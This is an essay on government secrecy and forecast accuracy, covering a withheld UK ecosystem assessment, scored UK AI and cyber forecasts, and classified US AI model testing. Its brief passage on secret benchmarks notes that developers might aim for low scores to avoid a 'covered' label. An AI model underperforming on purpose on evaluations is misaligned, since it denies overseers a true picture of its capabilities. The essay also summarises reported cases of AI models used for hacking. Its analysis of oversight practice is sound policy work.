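Three days after publication, *The Times* reported that it had seen a fuller internal version. According to Ares and colleagues, the newspaper found passages on more polarised politics in Britain, eco-terrorism, NATO being drawn into conflicts over food in Russia and Ukraine, and tension between China, India and Pakistan that could lead to nuclear war. ZNetwork's *For Their Eyes Only*, a campaigning account, also mentions an apparent forecast that damage to nature would cut national income by 12 per cent by 2030.

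The government has neither confirmed nor denied that this version exists. Toby Perkins, who chairs the Environmental Audit Committee, said in July that many of those present had seen a leaked copy. Creagh declined to discuss "different versions", but said that documents go through many drafts. The leaked text could in principle be an early draft that officials later corrected. ZNetwork reports that the Information Commissioner, who hears appeals over refused requests, sided with the government, and that at least five MPs, including a serving minister, failed to get access.

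Richard Nugee, a retired general who wrote a report on climate change for the Ministry of Defence, gave the Environmental Audit Committee the best case for publishing only a summary. His 120-page report was never published, but the ministry released a short, accurate synopsis and people acted on it. Nugee thought the ecosystem assessment was stark enough to prompt action too. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London replied that nobody can know whether a summary matches the full report without seeing both. Sarah Redicker, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, wanted the evidence behind the stronger claims about impacts and timing. Her request seems reasonable, because a fall of 12 per cent in national income within four years would be extraordinary and economists ought to be able to examine the calculation.

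The government may have good reasons to keep some of it secret. A British forecast of nuclear war between named countries could cause a diplomatic row, and the government has cited international relations as well as national security. Protecting informants is a much weaker reason here, because Nugee thought the sources were largely scientific papers. The risk of a diplomatic row also does not explain why the committee could not read the text in confidence. The leader of the Green Party was still demanding its release on 9 September 2026 (Williamson, 2026, *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse*).

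Laurie Laybourn, who runs a think tank on climate risks, told the committee about a "delayed disclosure trap". The longer a government hides the size of a threat, the more alarming the eventual admission will be, which gives the government more reason to keep hiding it. This could apply to any risk that grows slowly while officials watch it, including AI.

### Does publication put pressure on analysts?

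Rovner has argued, most fully in his 2011 book *Fixing the Facts*, that using intelligence to win public support for a policy encourages leaders to pressure their analysts. Suppose a president has publicly committed the country to a controversial policy and critics demand proof that it is necessary. The intelligence agencies have a reputation for independence, so their support is valuable, and any leak of their doubts would be embarrassing. The president therefore has a strong motive to make sure they agree. Without the public campaign, the president could have ignored an awkward assessment.

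In his article on Ukraine, Rovner gives an example from the Vietnam War. CIA analysts used captured documents and prisoner interrogations to estimate the insurgents' strength, and concluded that it was greater than the military believed. The White House intervened and the CIA backed down. The military's lower figure supported President Johnson's public claim that the strategy was working.

In the case of Iraq, the evidence that editors removed caveats is much stronger than the evidence that politicians influenced the analysis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) found that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had begun to influence analysts unduly. Republicans on the Senate committee noted that no analyst had reported being pressured, while Democrats saw ample evidence of intimidation, according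 to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. Asking analysts could not settle the matter, because people who sense what their superiors want may adjust their judgements without being ordered to and without noticing. Lord Hutton, the judge who led an earlier British inquiry, thought that Scarlett might have been "subconsciously influenced" by Blair's wishes.

The reply to Rovner is that secrecy hides such pressure. Johnson's officials could overrule the CIA because the argument was secret. If both figures had been public, journalists would have asked why officials chose the lower one. In the ecosystem case, the reported pressure was to withhold an assessment, and the public knows about it only because of leaks and a freedom-of-information request.

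Leaders can also bypass their analysts by releasing raw reports themselves. A former official wrote in Lawfare that the Trump White House had declassified selected raw reports to back claims about election interference that the agencies' finished analysis would not support. Analysts cannot prevent this by keeping their own work secret. If anything, secrecy makes it easier to mislead people, because they cannot compare the selected reports with the full assessment.

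Rovner is probably right that campaigning for a policy gives leaders a reason to interfere with intelligence, which is an argument against publishing it to support a campaign. The argument applies less to assessments that come out on a fixed schedule, whether or not they suit the government, and that include dissenting views. Even then, officials can leave out awkward subjects, as they may have done with election interference in the American threat assessment of 2026.

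### How the three cases compare

| | Iraq | Ukraine | Ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts in the public text | Editors cut many warnings and blurred dissents | Unclear, as most of the evidence is still secret | Confidence ratings throughout, but a fuller version is missing |
| What outsiders could check at the time | Very little | Troop movements | The scientific claims |
| Time until the truth was known | About two years | Under three months | Decades for some judgements |
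| Accountability | Several inquiries, with access to secret papers | Events vindicated the main warning | Hearings without access to the fuller version |

Accountability depended heavily on how soon the truth came out. The failure to find weapons in Iraq forced governments to open their files while most of the people responsible were still in public life, although Chilcot's report took until 2016. The invasion of Ukraine embarrassed those who had doubted the warning, and the head of French military intelligence lost his job within weeks.

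A comparable moment is unlikely for the ecosystem assessment. It says that boreal forests might start to collapse from 2030, but that the collapse would take 40 to 100 years, and that the Himalayan ecosystem could take as long as 1,000. If something it calls a "realistic possibility" doesn't happen, that won't prove the judgement wrong either. The officials responsible will have retired long before anyone can be sure whether the withheld passages exaggerated the risks or the published ones understated them. Annex B's forecasts covered a much shorter period, mostly only to 2025, but Sunak had still left office by then.

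## How well have published forecasts about AI held up?

Most of the forecasts in Annex B ran only to 2025, so anyone can now compare them with events without seeing the secret evidence behind them. Nearly all the forecasts that outsiders can check turned out right. But several were very easy to get right, one was a near miss, and there were too few to show how good the drafters were at forecasting.

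### When was the deadline?

"By 2025" ordinarily means before the year begins. But the drafters also wrote "to 2025", which could include the whole year, and their "next 18 months" may have run to April. Other British usage doesn't settle the question. In January 2024 the NCSC described the threat "to 2025" in an assessment that looked two years ahead, which suggests it meant the end of the year. In the same list of judgements, it called more advanced uses of AI unlikely "before 2025", which can only mean the start.

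The choice doesn't change any of the clear verdicts below, though the forecast about automated hacking came much closer to failing by December 2025 than by January. A calendar date would have avoided the problem.

### The Brier score

Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the mean of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

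Annex B gives ranges, so a scorer has to choose a number within each, most obviously the midpoint. "Unlikely" covers 25 to 35 per cent, with a midpoint of 30. An "unlikely" forecast therefore scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if the event does not happen and (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does. Squaring penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so a forecast of a "remote chance", or about 2.5 per cent, would score 0.95 if the event happened.

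### Annex B's results

| Judgement | Term and range | What happened | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source models will be more capable than leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | They drew level in mid-2024, then fell behind again | Did not happen | 0.02 |
| AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | AI did large parts of some attacks, but people still directed them | Did not happen | 0.09 |
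| The pace of development will slow | Unlikely, 25–35% | Models kept improving at least as fast | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| Physical supply chains will remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certainly, 95–100% | Attackers still needed materials | Held | 0.00 |
| Less skilled attackers will manage attacks that were beyond them | Almost certainly, 95–100% | AI companies caught some doing so | Happened | 0.00 |
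| Activists and lone actors will use generative AI | Likely, 55–75% | They did | Happened | 0.12 |
| AI will make scams, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely, 80–90% | Criminals adopted AI, but its effect is hard to isolate | Probably happened | 0.02 |
| Governments will lack full insight into companies' progress | Highly likely, 80–90% | Companies still keep much of it private | Happened | 0.02 |
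| AI will speed up some related technologies, such as biotechnology | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | It sped up some laboratory design work | Disputable | 0.30 or 0.20 |
| Criminals will create novel malware with AI | "Less likely", no range | Little public evidence of it | Looks right | None |

The first eight average about 0.05. If the ninth counts as having happened, the average rises to 0.07.

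The forecast that open-source models would not overtake closed ones was correct, but by a narrower margin than its wording, "highly unlikely", might suggest. Anyone can download and run open-source models, though many developers release only the parameters and not everything needed to rebuild the model. On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests of capability, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched but did not overtake the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed level with the best until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, depending on the test.

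"Fully automate computer hacking" is harder to judge because the drafters did not define it. Computer worms have spread without human help since the 1980s, so the drafters presumably meant that an AI could carry out a whole attack on a realistic network by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models released up to October 2025 and found that they still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a later exercise in which models had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders. A Chinese model from June 2026 completed about 11 steps before stalling, roughly as many as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a leading model from November 2025.

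Real attackers had also come fairly close to full automation by then. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. A forecaster who had given full automation a 5 per cent chance would have scored 0.0025, far better than Annex B's 0.09. But given how close attackers came, Annex B's 30 per cent seems at least as sensible, and one outcome isn't enough to tell which forecaster understood the risk better.

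The forecast that progress would probably not slow down did well on either deadline. On Epoch AI's index, the best scores rose from 122 for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 141 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, or about a point a month. Scores then rose at least as fast, to about 150 for GPT-5 the following August. The index has no natural unit, so this comparison is rough, but a test of hacking skill also suggests that progress did not slow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks would take a human. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

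According to Las Vegas police, a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The case bears on two other judgements. It shows that at least one lone actor had used generative AI by the earliest possible deadline, though this was hardly the sophisticated attack the drafters had in mind. The soldier still needed a vehicle, fuel and fireworks, which fits the forecast that supply chains would remain an impediment. That forecast was also very safe, because it would have failed only if materials had stopped being an obstacle at all. The UK AI Security Institute found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. AI is therefore weakening a different barrier, the need for practical skill, and the supply forecast offers little reassurance about that.

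The best public evidence on less skilled attackers comes from companies that monitor misuse of their own models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic found signs that AI had let people with little skill work at the level of far more capable hackers. Anthropic can see only its own customers, so its evidence shows that this happened but not how common it was.

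In the forecast about novel malware, "less likely" presumably meant less likely than the frauds and other crimes in the sentence before. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that hackers were almost certainly using AI for "basic malware generation", and that AI would mostly improve existing methods. In November 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, still thought that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements fit the forecast, but they come from the government that made it, and investigators often cannot tell whether AI helped to write a piece of malware.

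### Claims that nobody can score

Many of Annex B's other statements cannot be scored. The annex says that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", but "could" is compatible with any outcome, and the annex does not specify how large a proportion or whether to count pages, views or hours of video. "The aggregate risk is significant" does not describe an event. The annex also says that physical risks would "likely rise", which at least expresses a probability, but it gives no measure of physical risk.

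Annex B also stated that unanticipated risks would "almost certainly" emerge. This was probably correct, but too general to help anyone prepare for a particular risk. Annex B does not mention emotional dependence on AI, for example. In a representative British survey of 2,028 people by the UK AI Security Institute, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and the institute cited high-profile cases of harm.

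The weakest forecast may be the drafters' unquantified prediction that political risks would become "as significant as digital risks" by 2025. In a study of nearly 2,500 British voters, the UK AI Security Institute found that about 13 per cent of those eligible to vote had used a chatbot to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, people who researched political questions with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet, which is mild evidence against the forecast. The study did not cover fake videos or bots on social media, and the institute acknowledged that other researchers had reached different results.

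### Why a good score proves little here

If the drafters' probabilities for the first three events in the table were exactly right, and the events were independent, the chance that none would happen was 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 42 per cent. If the true chance of each was only 10 per cent, and the drafters had badly exaggerated two of them, the chance was 73 per cent. The outcome therefore fits both accurate and alarmist forecasters. Testing whether "unlikely" means about 30 per cent would take dozens of such judgements, and roughly three in ten should come true if it does.

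The events were not independent either, because all three depended on how fast AI improved. A slowdown would have made fully automated hacking less likely, so the drafters were unlikely to be wrong about both. In effect, Annex B gave several versions of one forecast, that AI would keep improving quickly but not explosively.

Most of the remaining forecasts were so safe that a good score is almost no evidence of skill. The record also doesn't show whether secret intelligence helped. Testing that would have required outside experts to give probabilities for the same questions in October 2023, and nobody seems to have asked them to.

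### The NCSC's two assessments

The NCSC uses the same probability yardstick and also combines classified intelligence with public sources. Its assessments focus more on one subject than Annex B does, which makes them easier to check.

| Date | Judgement | Term and range | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Attackers will make more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Did not happen, as far as the public knows; scores 0.09 |
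| January 2024 | AI will make it harder to fix flaws before attackers exploit them | Highly likely, 80–90% | Happened; scores 0.02 |
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certainly, 95–100% | Probably happened, but AI's share is unclear |
| May 2025 | AI will further shorten the time between disclosure of a flaw and its use, by 2027 | Almost certainly, 95–100% | Strong evidence that it can |
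| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks, to 2027 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Still open |

The January 2024 assessment assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the forecast period. It was honest to state this assumption, but it makes the forecasts harder to judge, because a defender of the agency could excuse any failure by calling some new model a breakthrough.

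One part of the NCSC's reasoning has held up poorly. It expected sophisticated hacking with AI to depend on expertise and good training data, such as a large private collection of malware, and thought some states might have enough data to train their own model. This may have been true for most of the two years. But by 2026 general-purpose models had become very good at hacking without the attacker collecting data or training a model, and AISI found that the best downloadable ones were only four to seven months behind the leading models.

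The NCSC's May 2025 judgement about the speed of attacks looks better. Hackers can study a security update to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. The NCSC wrote that the gap between disclosure and attack had already shrunk to days. A year later Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 21 security updates for the core of Windows, and the model built complete attacks from eight of them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 a Chinese model that anyone can download did the same with Firefox updates that users had not yet received, for roughly $1,000 each.

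Those were experiments, but criminals have become faster too. Digital Today reported that attackers exploited a flaw in one AI development tool 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program in less than ten hours. It isn't clear whether AI helped them. Martin noted that, as of November 2026, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The agency has so far predicted what attackers could do with AI better than how much they would do with it.

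The forecast about fully automated attacks has the same ambiguity as Annex B's. "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, so the forecast has either a few weeks or a little over a year left to run. Such an attack now looks more likely than it did in May 2025, because AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If someone carries out such an attack before the deadline, the forecast will score 0.49. That would be a disappointing result but not an absurd one, since "unlikely" is treated here as a 30% chance, and three in ten such events should happen.

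The NCSC's choice of terms for likelihood is sometimes puzzling. In January 2024 it called an increase in the volume and impact of attacks "almost certain". *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the agency's 2026 annual review, calls it only "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, although the evidence had become much stronger by then. The two claims differ, so the change in wording may mean nothing, but the agency could have explained it. The agency has also issued new projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Each new assessment could include a short table showing how the last one had held up, which would take little work and reveal no secrets.

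### How accurate are intelligence forecasts in general?

The best evidence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts put numbers from 0 to 10 on their forecasts, then removed the numbers from the finished reports. Two outside specialists then worked out what had happened.

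The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The analysts had given numbers for 1,943 of these forecasts. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts were too vague for the specialists to say clearly whether they had come true. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

The forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.074, and 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, and Mandel and Barnes could improve the results by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by replacing 75 per cent with 90. They also checked whether the exclusions had made the analysts look more accurate. The score worsened to 0.090 when they added forecasts with unclear outcomes, and to 0.097 when they instead added forecasts with words such as "could" and "might", which they counted as 50 per cent, but both scores are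 still good. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and found much the same pattern.

Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had found that political experts forecast poorly, was only partly persuaded. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, pointed out that 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead and that more than half earned near-perfect scores, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. They compared this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, which rarely changes. The specialists had rated each question's difficulty only after the answer could be known, when most outcomes seem more predictable.

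Tetlock and Mellers also objected that the Brier score treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. An analyst who was wrong only once, about the outbreak of a world war, would have an excellent average. The most important warnings about AI concern rare disasters, so an agency could earn a good score on phishing and fraud for years and still be wrong about a disaster.

The Canadian study shows that intelligence analysts can forecast well over a few months, in regions they know, when managers hold them to account. It is weaker evidence that they can forecast two years ahead for a technology that keeps surprising its own developers. Annex B's average of 0.05 does not show that its drafters forecast better than the Canadian analysts, because its questions were different and far fewer.

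### What readers hear

A forecast can be accurate and still mislead if readers understand its words differently from the people who wrote them. Sherman Kent, the early CIA analyst, discovered this in 1951, after an estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

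Ten years later, a similar misunderstanding may have contributed to the disaster at the Bay of Pigs. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), American military planners thought the invasion of Cuba had about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The writer meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. On the British yardstick, 30 per cent is "unlikely".

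Readers also tend to interpret vague words according to their own opinions. In one American study, participants read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* notes that these estimates closely followed the participants' personal forecasts. If the same happens with Annex B, readers already worried about AI will find it more alarming than sceptics do. The drafters printed the yardstick as the last figure in the paper, far from most of the words it explains.

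Headlines can change or omit a forecast's probability. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November 2026 that the use of AI-powered malware was "highly likely", which means 80 to 90 per cent on the agency's scale. Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*, covered the same forecast, but its headline said such malware was "likely" to hit British infrastructure by 2028, which means 55 to 75 per cent on the same scale. The headline of the agency's own press release, *Cyber chief*, gave no probability and said Britain was "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

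## Why did the United States make part of its AI testing secret?

Readers of Annex B could not see its secret sources, but they could compare its forecasts with later events. For some American tests of AI models, the public now has no findings to check. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations. In August the White House decided to keep its rules for reviewing new models private, even though they are not classified.

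Trump's order does not explain the secrecy, but the timing suggests that officials wanted to hide their test questions from hackers. Anthropic had discovered that its Claude Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the company delayed a public release and shared a preview with 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence so that they could start fixing the flaws. Concern about such models is a good reason to hide the test questions, but it is much harder to find a security reason for hiding the review rules.

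### Secret tests before 2026

The American government was already planning classified tests of AI under President Biden. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, had a classified annex on subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI. The public text divided the testing among several agencies. The American AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, led voluntary, unclassified tests of models before their release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive hacking. The Energy Department took on nuclear and radiological risks, where even a test question can be secret by law.

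Other agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, so one civilian office could see most of the results. The institute had to summarise its own findings for the president at least once a year, but these provisions did not require it to tell the public. The reports it did publish were voluntary, and officials could end them without changing any law.

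Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old one outdated and complained of "ideological mandates", but did not criticise how it divided tests into open and classified.

### How much did CAISI publish?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and its agreements with companies allowed testing in classified environments.

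Most of these evaluations were out of public view long before the June instruction. Before the instruction, CAISI had published reports on three releases by Chinese companies: DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Under its earlier name, it had also published two joint reports with its British counterpart in late 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. That makes at least five public evaluations, or roughly one in eight of the 40. The share is approximate because NIST has not listed the 40, one report can cover several models, and the total may not include the work from 2024.

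The few public reports were useful because other people could check them. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found that leading Chinese models were roughly eight months behind leading American ones. Its staff described the chips they used, the model's settings and the amount of text it could process on each task. They also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result, which made it less likely that they had set the model up badly. Other researchers could download the model and repeat the tests themselves.

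### The June instruction

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order. According to the report, the officials were increasingly concerned that models such as Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the newspaper that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

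Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. The newspaper described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. An office that cannot publish its findings has less influence over the public debate. Outsiders cannot tell how much, if at all, each motive mattered.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and companies improve their own tests. He did not ask them to declassify the new tests. Budd also wanted American businesses to know about security weaknesses in Chinese models, and both evaluations he cited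 were of DeepSeek.

CAISI continued to publish some reports on Chinese models. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the newspaper's report. In July, the UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on another Moonshot model. The testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models.

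Apart from these two reports, CAISI does not seem to have resumed publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, says the centre has stopped publishing its research. If officials meant the pause to last only until the order's testing system was ready, they have not explained why it continued. CAISI appears to have published no evaluation of an American model since the order.

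There is a reasonable explanation for treating Chinese models differently. Secrecy would have protected very little, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and Moonshot had announced that Kimi K3 would soon be available to download too. The two reports also didn't expose any American company's trade secrets. But the exception is convenient for the government as well, because people who read only the published evaluations will learn that Chinese models are behind American ones and almost nothing about how dangerous the American models are.

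The UK AI Security Institute has filled part of the gap. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list weaknesses found by the institute, but none found by CAISI. The institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was still testing models as before.

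The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to the Associated Press story, its officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The centre has no permanent leader and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

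### What the executive order says

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, is about defending computer systems. Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system together. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. The system works like this:

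1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard set of tests, for advanced hacking abilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. Officials share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".
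4. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
5. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality and security protect the model during that time.
6. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as the operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

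The 30 days end when a company releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September. Many news reports shorten the rule to "30 days before release", which would suggest a start in early October.

The wording is also unclear about who decides what is "appropriate" to share. The next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share assessments, while Breaking Defense and others took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The second reading fits the text better, since the only thing officials "determine" in the previous sentence is the threshold. But on that reading, the order does not specify who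 must decide whether a company may see its own results.

### Is the review compulsory?

Access to companies' models under the order is voluntary, though people sometimes describe the order as requiring companies to submit them for review. Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Hours before a planned signing ceremony, Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day period because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said the order's shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

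Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a company can decline the program but not the label. The order's text supports this, but the NSA cannot easily test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so an unwilling company would probably receive the label only after release, when anyone can use the model. The order also attaches no legal duties to the label.

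In practice, a company might feel it had little choice. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that if the 30 days ran out while officials and a developer still disagreed about a model's risks, the developer could apparently go ahead but might face legal and financial retaliation. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. A federal judge found the labelling unconstitutional. The ban on licensing applies only to section 3 and does not limit the government's other powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

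### The unpublished rules

Officials finished the voluntary framework, which sets out the detailed rules for these reviews, by the deadline at the start of August. The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many people expected to read it. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not plan to publish the framework.

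Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

- It covers closed models, meaning those that a company does not let others download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models.
- Officials must store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them.
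- Several officials take part in a review, rather than a single office.

The leaked definition is vaguer than the order, which concerns only hacking. Excluding open models also leaves a gap in a system designed to protect computer networks, because criminals can download an open model and remove its safeguards. The government may have excluded them because a Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA a model 30 days early, but that doesn't explain the exclusion of American open models.

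Even the companies that took part have had to rely on memory for the rules, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. They had commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at a meeting in early August. Axios' sources also said the framework had no process for telling the public about incidents caused by unreleased models. A breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had just shown why such a process might be useful.

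Companies that were not invited knew even less. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had said the rules would probably resemble tests already under way. If so, the secrecy did little harm to the largest companies, which knew those tests, but a smaller company had to decide whether to join a programme without seeing its terms.

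The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) stressed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records showed very little of the framework.

### Has the government blocked models in secret?

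One news outlet, Axios, has reported that the reviews go further than the order suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and said it was unclear why officials kept it hidden.

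The claim is important, but VandeHei did not name the models, say how many there were or identify a source for it. Some of them may already be publicly known, since the government openly restricted two Anthropic models in June and, as Transformer reported, delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The order does not give officials the power to reject a model, so if there were others, either the companies must have agreed to hold them back or officials must have relied on another law or on informal pressure.

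VandeHei approved of the government's caution and called its recent work with the companies "smart, proactive thinking". The caution may well be right for particular models, but without a list of the NSA's decisions or reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped dangerous products or misjudged harmless ones.

### What needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. To find out whether a model can break into a power company, testers might copy a real network, including its flaws. Publishing that test would give attackers a guide. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the system as a whole but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The NSA may also want the tests to include hacking techniques it uses in its own spying, though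 no public document confirms this.

Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the test. With most tests, the concern is that such training will inflate scores, but a company that wanted to avoid the label would want a low score.

An agency can keep a test's questions secret and still publish its rules. In July NIST launched a public evaluation platform that hides the test data but gives all developers the same metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). The platform doesn't replace CAISI's reports, because its first three tasks, according to NIST's announcement, involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. But it does show that the government knows how to protect a test without hiding the rest of the evaluation.

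| What the government withholds | Who can see it | How strong is the case for secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking tests | Officials with clearance | Strong, because the tests could help attackers and developers could train on them |
| The threshold | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | Mixed, because developers could aim just below it but cannot plan without it |
| The review framework | Officials and the companies they invite | Weak, because it is unclassified and mostly about procedure |
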